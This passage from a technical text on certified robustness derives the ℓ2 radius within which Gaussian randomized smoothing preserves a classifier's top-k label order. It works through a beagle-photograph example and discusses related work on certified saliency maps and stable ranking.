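For Gaussian noise, the half-space bounds are enough to solve it when the label probabilities are known. Number the labels from most to least probable. The first k keep their places if each stays ahead of the next one, including label k ahead of label k + 1. By the top-1 formula applied to each pair, this holds for every r below

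min over i = 1, …, k of (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_{i+1}) ).

This radius is tight if the base classifier outputs one label per copy. The proof applies the construction used for the top-1 radius to the closest pair. A group bound would not help, because a single swap breaks the order.

For the beagle photograph, the three pairs have radii of 0.136σ, 0.256σ and 0.123σ, so the order is certified up to 0.123σ, the same radius as for the set. Each extra place adds another pair, so the radius for the order never increases with k and never exceeds the top-1 radius.

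When we estimate the probabilities by sampling, we can again run PREDICT at level α/2 and divide the rest, this time among k lower bounds and k upper bounds. With 100,000 noisy copies of the beagle photograph, this certifies the order up to a radius of about 0.10σ.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) applies a similar pairwise comparison to saliency maps, which score how much each pixel influenced a prediction. It certifies that one pixel's smoothed score stays at least as high as another's within an ℓ2 radius, and uses this to certify how many of the K highest-scoring pixels remain the same.

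When two labels are nearly tied, any certificate for their order has a tiny radius. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) returns more than k items when needed to avoid breaking near-ties at the end of the list. If two sets of scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance, the resulting lists share at least k items. The method is designed to keep a list stable when one training example is removed, and it does not by itself limit how much an attacker can change the scores.
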